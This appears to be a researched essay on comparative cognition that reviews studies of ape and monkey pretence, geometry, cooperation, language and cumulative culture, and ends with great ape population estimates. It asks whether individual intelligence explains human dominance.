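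Kanzi was not simply drawn to the cup the experimenter had handled last, since, as ScienceBlog's *The bonobo who can pretend* points out, that would have led him to the wrong one. But the psychologist Juan Carlos Gómez suggested a simpler explanation in Science Media Centre Spain's *Bonobo Kanzi shows that the ability to imagine is not unique* (2026). Kanzi may have learned to point to cups with something in them, and chosen the only cup nobody had turned over because it might hold something he could not see. Daniel Povinelli, one of Penn's co-authors, similarly suggested in Scientific American's *Do apes have an imagination* that Kanzi may have noticed which cup the researcher had left alone.

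The test with real juice does not rule out Gómez's explanation. It shows that Kanzi did not think the pretend juice was just as real, but an animal that thought a cup might contain something would also prefer one that was visibly full. In a better control, the experimenter would pretend to fill only one cup, handle both equally and empty neither.

In *Can apes play pretend* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), Michael Tomasello says he would need to see Kanzi pretend to pour water himself, as two-year-old children do. Kanzi also grew up among people and learned to use symbols, so his scores may show what a bonobo can do with that upbringing rather than what most bonobos do.

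### Monkeys and shapes

People spot an odd shape more easily when regular figures such as squares are involved. In an earlier study, Mathias Sablé-Meyer and colleagues found no such advantage in baboons and suggested that only humans represent shapes by discrete, symbolic properties such as right angles and parallel sides. Li, Boni and colleagues (2026), in *Continuity in geometric intuition between humans and monkeys*, tested this idea with a task in which the subject sees a shape and then picks its match, which is sometimes rotated. The subjects were four macaques, four baboons, 55 American preschoolers and 77 Tsimane' adults from the Amazon who had little schooling, according to Cockerill (2026), in *Monkeys Have Geometric Skills On Par With Human Preschoolers, Study Suggests*.

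Li and colleagues compared the choices with three measures of how alike two shapes are, based on simple visual detail, overall visual form, and a list of symbolic properties. They also reanalysed the earlier odd-one-out data, in which the adults were Himba people from Namibia. The table gives the weights for the two measures that predicted choices best. A weight of zero would mean the measure did not help predict the group's choices.

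| Group | Matching: visual form | Matching: symbolic properties | Odd one out: visual form | Odd one out: symbolic properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 3.77 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 1.06 |
| Preschoolers | 2.95 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Monkeys | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.62 |

The monkeys' weights for symbolic properties were close to the adults' in one task and the preschoolers' in the other. If only humans used these properties, the monkeys' weights should have been near zero. Nautilus' *Monkeys interpret shapes similarly to humans* reports that the human groups were still more accurate overall.

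These weights show which description of the shapes best predicts a monkey's choices, not that the monkey thinks in symbols. Li and colleagues suggest that much of what looks symbolic may come from recognising a shape at any angle. That undermines the claim that humans have a special geometric code, but it also weakens the evidence that monkeys have symbols. Cantlon and Piantadosi, whose theory the study tested, were its senior authors. *Monkeys understand shapes in almost the same way as humans* (Oman Observer, 2026) reports that the study did not test harder geometry, such as combining simple shapes into complex ones, and that pigeons beat people at some shape-matching tasks.

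### How to interpret partial success

An animal that scores above chance but below people refutes the claim that only humans can do the task. The score does not prove that the animal has a weaker version of the human ability, because it may be using a different method that works less well. Fagot's baboons did well with sixteen pictures, and only the test with two showed that they were probably judging how varied the pictures were. Complete failure is also ambiguous, because an animal that can hold only three items in mind will fail completely at ABBA even if it lacks only the capacity for a fourth.

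The kinds of mistakes people and apes make are more informative than a single score. If apes have the same ability as people but less capacity, then people should start to make apes' mistakes when they have less capacity available. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite some evidence that adults who have to keep other information in mind while solving analogies begin to match objects that look alike instead of objects with the same role. Penn and colleagues think animals are limited to that kind of similarity, so at least part of this difference between humans and animals may be one of degree.

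## Shared intentionality and language

If a particular ability gave humans their power over other apes, it was probably a social one, because nobody can clear a forest or guard a reserve alone. The two main candidates are language and shared intentionality, which is the capacity and motive to form joint goals and joint attention with others.

### From joint attention to group norms

The theory of shared intentionality comes mainly from the psychologist Michael Tomasello. In *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* (2022), he grants that apes know a good deal about other minds, including what others can see and are trying to do. But he thinks apes lack the human way of coordinating their minds with someone else's, which builds up in four steps.

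1. In joint attention, two people look at the same thing, and each knows that the other knows they are both looking.
2. With a joint goal, each wants the two of them to do something together, such as carrying a table, and understands both roles.
3. With a joint commitment, each owes it to the other to continue until both have what they wanted. Someone who has to stop early asks permission or apologises.
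4. With group norms, the "we" grows from two partners to a whole group, whose members follow the same conventions and rules even if they have never met.

Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera (2017), in *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, suggest that small-scale cooperation of this kind began around 2 million years ago and was well established by 400,000 years ago. Early humans had come to depend on finding food together, and they avoided partners who would not share it. Group norms emerged later, starting about 150,000 years ago, as groups competed with one another.

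Wolf and Tomasello tested joint attention by having apes and children watch a video beside an adult. In one condition, the adult looked at the subject just as the video began, so that each could know the other was watching. Children afterwards stayed closer to an adult who had given them this look, but the look made no difference to the chimpanzees. From about the age of one, infants also point at things just to share their interest. Tomasello and Carpenter watched three chimpanzees raised by people and never saw one hold up an object to show someone.

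Sauciuc and Persson (2023), in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory*, object that this definition of joint attention is too demanding and reflects the habits of Western families. They cite a comparison of infants in three human and three chimpanzee settings. It counted any engagement with a partner about a shared topic and found nothing unique to humans. They also report that chimpanzees and bonobos are more likely to give alarm calls when their companions have not noticed the danger, which looks like an attempt to inform them. The human advantage in joint attention therefore depends partly on a strict definition. Joint goals are easier to test, because an experimenter can see what an animal does when its partner fails to cooperate.

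### When a partner stops cooperating

In *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees*, Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006) gave four two-person tasks to 32 children aged 18 or 24 months and three chimpanzees aged 33 to 51 months. In one task, both partners had to pull the ends of a long tube to release a reward. In another, they held opposite sides of a small trampoline and made a block bounce. Partway through, the adult partner stopped for 15 seconds and only looked at the subject.

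Every child tried at least once to bring the adult back, for example by pointing at the apparatus or pushing a handle towards him. The younger children communicated in 60 per cent of the interruptions on average and the older ones in 64 per cent. The chimpanzees did not try to bring their partner back in any of their 22 interruptions, although the partner was a familiar caretaker and the problem-solving tasks yielded food. They left, played alone or tried to get the food by themselves. The children seemed to value the activity itself, since 30 of the 32 tried to put a toy back into the apparatus after getting it out.

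The 2006 study tested only three young chimpanzees, a small sample for a claim about a species. Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues (2025), in *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game*, got a different result when they played tug-of-war with 23 apes, using a garden hose. The adult apes had to hold back their strength to keep the game going. When the human dropped the hose and stood still, nine of 13 adult bonobos and three of five adult chimpanzees tried to restart the game on the first trial, often by offering the hose. None of the five infant bonobos did so on the first trial, so the chimpanzees in 2006 may have been too young. If so, apes still develop this behavior later than children, who show it at 18 months.

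Heesen and colleagues did not test how apes react to a motionless human who has not just been playing with them, so some of the apes' gestures may have been general bids for attention. Handing back the hose is harder to explain as a bid for attention, but an ape may want to keep playing without feeling that its partner is obliged to continue.

Experiments separate the two possibilities better when one partner has a reason to quit. Greenberg and colleagues had pairs of chimpanzees work together for food, but gave one animal its share midway. That animal almost always took the food and left. Children in the same position kept working until their partner was rewarded too. Bonobos may come closer to the human pattern. *Evidence of joint commitment in great apes' natural joint actions* reports that bonobos called away from grooming sometimes signalled to their partner before leaving, especially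 if the partner ranked higher or was not a close companion. Tomasello counts taking leave as a sign of commitment, though a bonobo might also do it to avoid trouble with a superior.

The chimpanzees' most striking weakness was in communication. In one experiment, two chimpanzees could leave a few raisins to get bananas, but only if both went. Usually one set off and the other followed. When a barrier made it hard to see each other, they succeeded less often, yet they never called or gestured before leaving the raisins, whereas children often did. In another experiment, most chimpanzees recognised which tool a partner needed and handed it over. But when only the first chimpanzee could see which of two boxes held the tools, and its partner had to find them, it never overtly gestured towards the right box.

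### Hunting in the wild

Chimpanzees in many populations hunt monkeys in groups. The primatologist Christophe Boesch described hunters in the Taï forest taking different roles. Some drove the monkeys through the treetops, others blocked their escape, and sometimes another waited ahead in ambush. Boesch objected that Tomasello's theory disregarded such observations in favour of tests on captive apes, which have never had to hunt with a partner. This is a serious objection to the 2006 experiment, whose subjects had grown up with people. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, chimpanzee groups also differ in their tolerance of one another around food, which affects cooperation, and they differ by more than the supposed difference between species.

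Tomasello agrees that group hunting is almost certainly the most complex cooperation among nonhuman primates, and that each hunter takes account of what the others are doing and intending. But he thinks one chimpanzee takes the risk of starting and the rest follow, without first forming a joint goal. The roles Boesch described are compatible with both accounts. Chimpanzees could surround a monkey because they share a plan, or because each goes where it has the best chance of a catch given where the others are. What a successful hunter does for its partners would be better evidence, but sharing meat is ambiguous too, since an animal may give it up to stop others begging.

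### What language adds

A speaker who knows the phrase "bad dancer" and learns the word "mopper" immediately understands "bad mopper". *Compositionality in human and animal communication* (Klinedinst, 2025) uses this example to show that people build meanings by rule instead of memorising each phrase. With 1,000 nouns, 100 verbs and the pattern "noun, verb, noun", a speaker can form 100 million sentences (1,000 × 100 × 1,000) without memorising any of them. Rules that apply to their own results remove the limit, since "great" can be added to "grandmother", then to "great-grandmother", and so on.

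People can also use language to refer to absent things. An alarm call warns of a nearby leopard, but a sentence can describe where the leopard slept yesterday or what everyone should do if it returns.

One individual's discovery can therefore reach a whole group with little effort. Suppose that during a drought each of 100 apes has a 1 per cent chance of finding a new spring. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. If the finder can tell the others, every ape has that same chance of learning where the water is. If the apes can't communicate or follow a successful companion, each has only its own 1 per cent chance. In this example, sharing information helps far more than doubling every ape's skill at searching, which would raise each one's chance only to 2 per cent.

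### Apes taught to use symbols

In the late 1940s, Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki at home and taught her to say about four words. Later researchers turned to gestures and symbols because chimpanzees have poor control of their voices. Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught Washoe more than a hundred signs from American Sign Language. Herbert Terrace's team taught Nim about 125 signs, which he often strung together. In 1979, however, Terrace concluded that Nim was not making sentences. Unlike a child's, Nim's strings did not grow steadily longer, and films showed that they often repeated what a teacher had just signed.

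Other apes gave better evidence of combining symbols. *Overlooked evidence for semantic compositionality and signal reduction in wild chimpanzees* reports that Lana, a chimpanzee, could understand and produce messages whose meaning depended on their parts. *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* reports that the bonobo Kanzi also understood word order. However, he had the trouble with longer requests described earlier.

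Trained apes used their symbols almost entirely to ask for things, according to Tomasello. Some researchers report that the apes also made comments, but Tomasello thinks they were then naming something connected with the situation, without trying to share their interest in it. If he is right, an ape with perfect grammar might still pass on very little knowledge.

*Meaning as mentalization* describes Tomasello's account, in which children start learning language through joint attention. A child can learn what "ball" means because the child and the adult both know they are attending to the same ball. If so, shared intentionality came first and made language possible.

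### How wild bonobos combine calls

The simplest combinations add meanings together, so a blond dancer is both blond and a dancer. In others, one part modifies the other, so a bad dancer may be a good person who dances badly. Linguists call the first kind trivial compositionality and the second nontrivial. Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025), in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, reported that wild bonobos combine calls in both ways.

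Berthet recorded about 700 calls and call combinations in the Kokolopori reserve in the Democratic Republic of Congo. For each, she noted about 300 contextual details, such as whether the caller was feeding and whether another group was near, and what happened in the next two minutes, according to Harvard Gazette's *Turns out, bonobos ‘talk’ a lot like humans* (2025). The researchers placed the calls on a statistical map, where calls made in similar circumstances lay close together, and treated a call's average position as its meaning. A peep seemed to mean roughly "I would like to" and a whistle "let's stay together". A peep followed by a whistle occurred in tense social situations, such as displays of dominance. Four combinations appeared to be compositional, three of them nontrivially.

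In Scientific American's *Bonobos’ Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language*, one linguist suggested that the nontrivial combinations might be more like idioms, such as "break a leg", whose meaning people learn as a whole. The researchers replied that the combinations' meanings were still related to those of their parts. But Klinedinst points out that this can be true of idioms too, and that the study identified no general rule that works across combinations. Without such a rule, a bonobo could have memorised the meaning of each of the four combinations.

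The statistics are a more serious problem. Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026), in *Structure without semantics*, replaced the recorded details with random ones and repeated the analysis 10,000 times. A significant pattern should have appeared in about 5 per cent of the runs, but it appeared in 34.5 per cent. When they also kept the gaps in the original data, the figure rose to 84.3 per cent. They then devised another test, in which they shuffled the names of the calls among the real recordings. About 26 per cent of the shuffled versions separated the calls at least as well as the true names did, so the separation could easily have arisen by chance.

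The new test does not show that bonobo calls are meaningless. It tests all 26 types of call and combination together with equal weight, which adds noise because a combination recorded five times counts as much as a common call. There is also experimental evidence that the calls carry information. In *Bonobos Extract Meaning from Call Sequences*, captive bonobos that heard recordings of others' food calls searched more where they could expect that kind of food. But the 2025 data do not establish that wild bonobos combine calls by rule. Even if later work establishes this, seven calls allow only 49 ordered pairs, and Townsend himself describes the bonobos' system as orders of magnitude simpler than human language.

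### Whether either ability explains dominance

Modern human power clearly requires cooperation among large numbers of people, and it is hard to see how they could cooperate on that scale without language. But cooperation alone is not enough. Ants carry loads together, and marmosets and tamarins help raise one another's young, yet none of them controls the fate of other species as humans do. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy argues that humans began to develop shared intentionality because they shared the care of infants, so babies had to win the attention of several adults. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera agree that this explains the skills of infants, but doubt that it could have produced languages and institutions, which solve problems that only adults face.

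Cantlon and Piantadosi think greater general capacity had to come first. Learning from others requires watching passively and keeping up with another individual's pace, which is harder than learning by trial and error. Language also requires a large memory. They cite an estimate that people acquire an average of 2,000 bits of information about word meanings every day from birth to adulthood, or about 13 million bits over 18 years. Apes raised among people hear plenty of words but learn far fewer than people do, so exposure and company are not enough.

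By contrast, the cultural intelligence hypothesis of Herrmann and colleagues puts social skills first. The two views are partly compatible, because intelligence and social skills each make the other more useful. In the example of the spring, doubling everyone's skill at searching raises an ape's chance of finding water from 1 to 2 per cent if nobody shares, and from 63 to 87 per cent if the group shares. Extra intelligence helps animals much more if they already cooperate, so evolution may have increased both together. If it did, it would make little sense to credit human dominance to only one of them.

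Tomasello dates group norms to long before farming, so shared intentionality explains the timing of human population growth no better than larger brains do. Shared intentionality must have needed something else to produce that growth, probably knowledge that built up over generations.

### Whether cooperation and language are part of intelligence

Shared intentionality includes both skills, such as working out what a partner knows about your own knowledge, and motives, such as wanting to share. Most definitions of intelligence would include the skill in this example. But a chimpanzee that walks away once it has its food may understand the task and not care whether its partner eats. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, so on their definition, having less cooperative goals does not make an agent less intelligent. If human dominance depends heavily on motives,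 then intelligence does not fully explain it.

Using language is a cognitive skill, and intelligence tests often measure vocabulary. But a child learns language from other people, so an adult's skill with it, like skill at arithmetic, partly belongs to the group. The power that comes from language also belongs mainly to groups, since a person alone in a forest with a gorilla cannot use language to decide what happens to the gorilla.

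One could define intelligence broadly enough to include all of this. Humans would then dominate apes because they are more intelligent, but "more intelligent" would cover sociability, inherited knowledge and group size, and there would be no reason to expect these to rise together in another kind of mind. The third step of the opening argument would be clearer as the claim that humans dominate other apes because they can share goals and information in large groups, with enough general capacity to make use of them. Humans outrank apes on the dimension that mattered, whether or not they outrank them on intelligence as a whole. The step about AI would also have to change, because a machine could beat every individual person at reasoning and still lack what gave humans their power.

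## Cumulative culture

Cumulative culture is the leading explanation of why human power grew when it did. It consists of knowledge and techniques that improve as people pass them on, until no individual could have invented them alone. According to Derex's *Cumulative Culture* (2026), Tomasello and colleagues introduced the term in 1993 to explain the gap between human and animal cultures.

### How knowledge builds up

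People learn to make fishing spears by copying someone who makes good ones. Some learners change the design, by accident or on purpose, and one change, perhaps a barb, helps the spear catch more fish. Other people then copy the barbed spear instead of the plain one, so the group keeps the improvement. Researchers compare this to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns forwards but not back. Later, somebody ties a cord to the barbed spear, making a harpoon that can hold a much larger animal.

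Fishing tools can improve without anyone knowing why barbs work. If learners tend to copy whoever catches the most fish, good designs spread and bad ones disappear. In an experiment that Derex and others published in 2019, people arranged weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track faster, and each person in a chain received the previous person's results. The wheels got faster, but the participants' understanding of them did not improve. Derex accepts that reasoning about causes may still speed up this kind of improvement.

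Small differences in how faithfully a group copies can have very large effects. Suppose that two groups consist of equally clever people, who come up with two new techniques in each generation. In one group 95 per cent of techniques survive from one generation to the next, and in the other 99 per cent do. If T is the number of techniques, f the share that survives and k the number of new inventions, the next generation has

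T′ = fT + k.

The number of techniques stops growing when losses equal inventions, which happens at k/(1 − f) techniques. The first group levels off at 2/0.05 = 40 techniques and the second at 2/0.01 = 200.

Now let existing techniques suggest new ones, as the spear and the cord suggested the harpoon. If every hundred techniques lead to three more in each generation, the equation becomes

T′ = (f + 0.03)T + k.

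The multiplier on T is 0.98 in the first group and 1.02 in the second. The table shows how many techniques each group has if both start with none.

| Generations | 95 per cent survive | 99 per cent survive |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 22 |
| 50 | 64 | 169 |
| 100 | 87 | 624 |
| 200 | 98 | 5,148 |

After ten generations, the two groups would be hard to tell apart. After 200, the second would have more than fifty times as many techniques as the first, though its members were born no cleverer. The first group could never have more than 100 techniques, while the second would have no limit.

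A larger population also helps, because more people have more ideas and a technique is less likely to be lost when more people try to learn it. If each learner has a 30 per cent chance of mastering a difficult technique, a group with five learners will lose it in about one generation in six, because 0.7⁵ is 0.17. With twenty learners, the risk is below one in a thousand. Laboratory experiments support both parts of the model. The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* reports that knowledge is more likely to accumulate when people can teach or talk, and in larger or partly connected groups.

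The model leaves out the time it takes to learn. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* includes it, and finds that the increasing time needed to learn what earlier generations knew can limit accumulation. A society with 5,000 techniques needs specialists, because no one could master them all in a lifetime.

### Stranded explorers and the Tasmanian case

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people are not clever enough to survive without inherited knowledge. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?*, he points to European explorers stranded in the Arctic or Australia, who often couldn't find food or make suitable clothes in places where Indigenous people had lived for thousands of years.

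*Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* discusses a standard example, Robert Burke's expedition across Australia in 1860. The following year, Burke and two companions, William Wills and John King, ran out of supplies at Cooper Creek, where the local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers learned to gather and grind nardoo themselves, but they probably left out steps that make it safe, and they wasted away while eating plenty of it. Burke and Wills died, but King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

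The three explorers had modern human brains, but they did not discover by reasoning what the Yandruwandha taught their children. They were exhausted, and they had weeks to learn what local people had a lifetime to learn. A larger and healthier party might have worked out more.

Henrich's more disputed example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. A few thousand people lived there when Europeans arrived. They had no bone tools and did not eat fish, though older Tasmanian sites contain both bone tools and fish bones. Henrich proposed in 2004 that the population had become too small to keep difficult skills. Learners usually fall a little short of the best craftsman they copy. In a large population somebody will match or surpass that craftsman by luck or talent, but in a small one this may not happen, and the skill declines.

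Archaeologists can date the disappearance of the bone tools more easily than they can explain it. Dwight Read, who co-wrote the low estimate of chimpanzees' working memory, replied to Henrich in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools suited their needs. Read argued that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends more on how risky their food supply is than on population size. The Tasmanians may also have given up fishing because hunting seals and gathering shellfish was a better use of their time. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued more broadly that population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity.

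Henrich also cites studies of Pacific islands, where larger populations had more sophisticated fishing tools. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd counted 13 kinds of tool for catching seafood on Malekula, which had 1,100 people, and 71 in Hawaii, which had 275,000. But they compared only ten societies, and there were large exceptions to the pattern. Tikopia had 1,500 people and 22 kinds of tool, while the Trobriand Islands had 8,000 people and only 19.

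The claim that small populations lose skills is therefore less secure than the claim that people depend on skills learned from earlier generations. Henrich needs only the second claim to argue that an individual's intelligence is a poor guide to human power.

### The three-stage puzzle box

If human power comes from accumulated knowledge, we need to know why other apes have so little of it. Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012) investigated this in *Identification of the social and cognitive processes underlying human cumulative culture*, the puzzle-box study that Cantlon and Piantadosi cite. They gave the box to groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, and children aged three and four. The puzzle had three stages, involving doors, buttons and a dial, and each stage gave a better reward than the last.

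One chimpanzee reached the third stage in 30 hours, and no capuchin did in 53. CBS News' *Why chimps didn't invent computers* reports that the chimpanzee's solution did not spread, and that training some chimpanzees to demonstrate the stages did not seem to help the others. Five of the eight groups of children showed cumulative learning, though they had less time. Science News' *Kids flex cultural muscles* reports that at least two children in each successful group solved all three stages. The children gave one another instructions, copied one another and shared the stickers they won. By contrast, Scientific American's *Sharing the Wealth (of Knowledge)* reports that chimpanzee mothers took treats from their own young. Dean and colleagues found that the children's success was associated with teaching, imitation and generosity.

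In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, the primatologist Victoria Horner suggested that children might be less generous if they were working for sweets. She also thought chimpanzees have the necessary abilities but need more time to invent a technique and more demonstrations to learn it.

A more serious gap in the experiment was that nobody had checked whether a child could open the box alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues tested this in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* (2020) and found that children could reach the final stage without help. The box therefore did not require knowledge beyond what one child could discover. Teaching and sharing may have helped the groups, but part of the children's lead over the chimpanzees could have come from better individual problem-solving.

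### Learning what nobody in the group could invent

Some researchers believe that apes never copy techniques. They think an ape that sees others handling nuts and stones becomes interested in these objects, then works out for itself how to crack a nut. Captive chimpanzees have invented nut-cracking without seeing it done, which supports this view. If they are right, ape culture cannot go beyond what one ape could discover alone.

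Two experiments published in March 2024 tested whether animals can learn from others what they fail to invent. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) worked with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a box, a chimpanzee had to fetch one of about 75 wooden balls lying nearby, pull out a drawer, hold it open against a spring, put in the ball and let the drawer close. No chimpanzee managed it in three months. The boxes stayed for another eight months, and keepers never found a ball inside one.

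The researchers then trained one female in each group in eight daily lessons. Over the next two months, 14 of the other chimpanzees learned the technique. Each had first watched at least nine successes, and chimpanzees that saw more successes learned faster. Learning from others was still unreliable, since one chimpanzee, Renate, watched 406 successes and never managed one. Van Leeuwen and colleagues leave open whether the learners copied the sequence of actions or only discovered which objects mattered and where to use them.

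Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, reported a similar result in an animal with a much smaller brain. To open a box and reach sugar water, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red one. Three colonies had access to the boxes for 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. Even the bees that the researchers trained would not touch the blue tab until they found sugar under it. But five of the 15 untrained bees that foraged with a trained one learned both steps, without getting a reward for the first.

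The five bees that learned may have done so in a simple way. Their companions all squeezed past both tabs in a single movement, while the five bees whose companions made two separate pushes learned nothing. A bee following close behind a squeezing companion made the same movement, and could repeat it later without understanding what the other bee was doing.

Given these results, the ability to learn something too hard to invent is probably not what separates humans from other animals. In both experiments, however, people devised the solution and taught it to the first animal. The experiments did not test whether chimpanzees or bees would improve a technique, or whether their companions would adopt the improvement.

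Chimpanzees often do not adopt improvements. *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* describes experiments in which chimpanzees practised a laborious way of getting a token out of a box, then watched a high-ranking female use a quicker one. Only a small minority switched at first, and most changed only after the researchers had made the old method much worse. In a group like that, a better technique may be lost when its inventor dies, even though the others could have copied it.

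### Mothers and young in the wild

Two studies widely covered in September 2026 add evidence from wild apes. Hernandez-Aguilar (2026), in *Savanna chimpanzee tool and fruit transfers facilitate the transmission of technological behaviours*, used camera traps at Dindefelo in Senegal, where chimpanzees fish for algae, ants and termites. Almost 15 hours of footage from 2017 to 2025 contained 33 tool transfers, mostly between mothers and their offspring. In most transfers, the recipient picked up a tool the other chimpanzee had abandoned or took one without resistance. A young male in the footage also appears to teach an infant named Fotti to crack a baobab fruit, according to Kuta (2026), in *Cameras Capture Adult Chimpanzees Passing Tools—and Know-How—to Their Young*.

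Hernandez-Aguilar considers the transfers a type of teaching. Biologists often define teaching as behaviour that disadvantages the teacher and helps a learner acquire a skill sooner, whatever the teacher intends. The giver spent less time using tools in the 30 seconds after a transfer than in the 30 seconds before, while the recipient used tools more and ate more. But an animal that has just lost its stick is bound to fish less, and one that has just gained a stick will probably fish more. The comparison shows that transfers disadvantaged the giver, but not that the recipient became more skilful. Simms (2026) reports in *Gli scimpanzé a lezione di utensili* that researchers still disagree about how far chimpanzees copy, teach or reinvent.

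The other study connects how young orangutans learn with what they eat years later. Revathe Thillaikumar and colleagues followed 21 wild orangutans in Sumatra from birth to independence at about eight and a half years old, according to ABC Color's *Así aprenden los orangutanes las habilidades para sobrevivir en la selva* (2026). An adult eats about 250 different foods, and some items in the forest are poisonous. In over 4,700 hours of observation, the young orangutans watched others up to five times as often as they explored by themselves, according to Humanistischer Pressedienst's *Wie junge Orang-Utans lernen, wirkt sich auf ihr Überleben aus*. Those that watched and explored a lot had the broadest diets, about three times as broad as those of the orangutans that did the least of either.

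The study does not prove that watching caused the broader diets, because a young orangutan that learns more may also differ in other ways, such as having a mother with a richer territory. If watching did cause them, Henrich is wrong to suggest that only humans depend on a large inheritance of knowledge. An orangutan without its mother would, like Burke at Cooper Creek, lack some of the knowledge it needed to feed itself. A clearer difference between humans and orangutans is that nobody has seen orangutans' inherited knowledge grow from one generation to the next.

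### Open-endedness

Some animal traditions do improve, however. Homing pigeons find more efficient routes when experimenters keep replacing one bird of a pair with a newcomer, because newcomers bring small improvements. Boesch argues that several techniques of wild chimpanzees, including nut-cracking and ways of getting honey, also built up in stages. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* points out that researchers have inferred this history from differences between groups, without observing it.

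Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude from such cases that neither accumulation nor faithful copying is unique to humans. They compared human culture with animal cultures and with other nongenetic ways parents pass on traits. For example, according to ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?*, a young leafcutter ant queen takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus to start a new colony. Over millions of years, this has made the fungus genetically different from its wild relatives. All the nonhuman systems eventually stop developing. Only human culture seems to have no limit, which Morgan and Feldman call open-endedness.

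In The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?*, the anthropologist Eli Elster writes, for example, that chimpanzees could learn over generations which rocks smash nuts best, but they can swing a rock in the hand only so hard. People passed that limit by tying the rock to a stick. The handle also gave them ideas for better ways to throw and cut. Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, makes the same distinction in general terms. Choosing better rocks improves the use of a familiar effect, while adding a handle exploits a new one, leverage. He argues that human culture is open-ended because people find new effects.

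In the model of the two groups, even the group that kept 99 per cent of its techniques stopped at 200 if its members did not combine them. When they did, the group's knowledge grew without limit. Faithful copying is still necessary, since the group that kept 95 per cent stopped at 100 even though its members combined techniques just as often.

Open-endedness partly names the difference between humans and other animals instead of explaining it. Elster acknowledges that researchers do not know how to measure it, what produces it or whether it has limits. Morgan suggests that other animals cannot easily imagine long sequences of actions or goals within goals. Making breakfast, for instance, includes getting out the pots, measuring the ingredients and cooking them, and each of these has its own steps. If Morgan is right, human culture has no obvious limit because individual humans have an ability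 that individual apes lack.

### Brains or societies

Henrich treats human power as a property of societies. No one person could make a rifle or a chainsaw from scratch, so comparing one human brain with one gorilla brain misses most of what allows people to clear a forest. Some of his evidence comes from societies that changed much faster than brains can evolve. In Britain, innovation rose after 1840, when anyone could post a letter for a penny. In the United States, IQ scores rose in rural towns when schools, roads and railways connected those towns to the rest of the country. Other things changed in both countries at the same time, but inherited ability probably did not.

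The usual reply is that chimpanzees also live in groups and have used tools for thousands of years, perhaps millions, yet they still crack nuts with a hand-held stone. Even apes raised among people pick up little of the culture around them. Cantlon and Piantadosi add that even theories that credit humans with a special talent for social learning rely heavily on general learning and memory. On this view, culture accumulates only if individuals can hold and combine enough information, so individual intelligence is the underlying cause.

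Differences between individual humans and chimpanzees must be part of the reason that humans developed cumulative culture and chimpanzees did not, since culture cannot explain its own origin. Those differences may include motives and control of the voice as well as intelligence. Culture better explains the growth of human power since the first farms, which was far too fast to result from changes in the brain.

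The two explanations are also compatible, and together they pose a problem for the single-scale view. In the model, a small improvement in copying or combining could raise the multiplier from 0.98 to 1.02. Two species could then differ only slightly in individual ability, yet one would stop at a hundred techniques while the other went on accumulating them. Bostrom may be right that a modest advantage was enough. But we could not infer from the size of the advantage how much power it brought, because that depends on where the threshold lies and how long the knowledge has been growing.

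The long period before farming is hard to explain by cumulative culture, as it is by individual intelligence. People have farmed for only the last 12,000 years or so, about 4 per cent of the time *Homo sapiens* has existed. The model predicts slow early growth, but faster than this. If the number of techniques had grown by 2 per cent per generation, then after 300,000 years, or 12,000 generations of 25 years, it would have more than a hundred digits.

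So for most of that time, knowledge must have grown far more slowly or disappeared about as fast as people added to it. Small, scattered groups may have kept losing techniques, and the unstable climate of the last ice age may have made farming impractical. Human minds may also have continued to change. Henrich himself rejects the idea that genetic evolution stopped about 50,000 years ago and that all later change was cultural.

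Someone who ranked the animals of Africa by individual intelligence 200,000 years ago would probably have put humans above gorillas, as people do now. But those humans lived in small bands with fire and spears, and the survival of gorillas did not depend on them.

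## Human dominance despite weaker bodies and senses

Today gorillas do depend on people for their survival. There are more than eight billion humans and probably fewer than a million other great apes, or about ten thousand people for each ape. Most of the estimates below come from CITES's *Great Apes (Hominidae spp.)* (2018), a status report for the treaty on trade in endangered species. Newer gorilla figures come from its successor, CITES's *Great Apes (Hominidae spp.)* (2023). The figure for western chimpanzees comes from Mongabay's *Western chimp numbers revised up to 53,000 but development threats loom* (2019), and the figures for Sumatra come from *Population status of Sumatran and Tapanuli orangutans*, by Hadi, Siregar and colleagues. For Borneo, the range spans two widely differing estimates from the 2010s.

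| Great ape | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| Western lowland gorilla | 300,000 |
| Eastern chimpanzee | 181,000 to 256,000 |
| Central chimpanzee | 129,000 |
| Bornean orangutan | 57,000 to 105,000 |
| Western chimpanzee | 53,000 |
| Bonobo | at least 15,000 to 20,000 |
| Sumatran orangutan | 11,700 |
| Nigeria-Cameroon chimpanzee | 4,400 to 9,300 |
| Grauer's gorilla | 6,800 |
| Mountain gorilla | just over 1,000 |
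| Tapanuli orangutan | 716 |
| Cross River gorilla | fewer than 300 |

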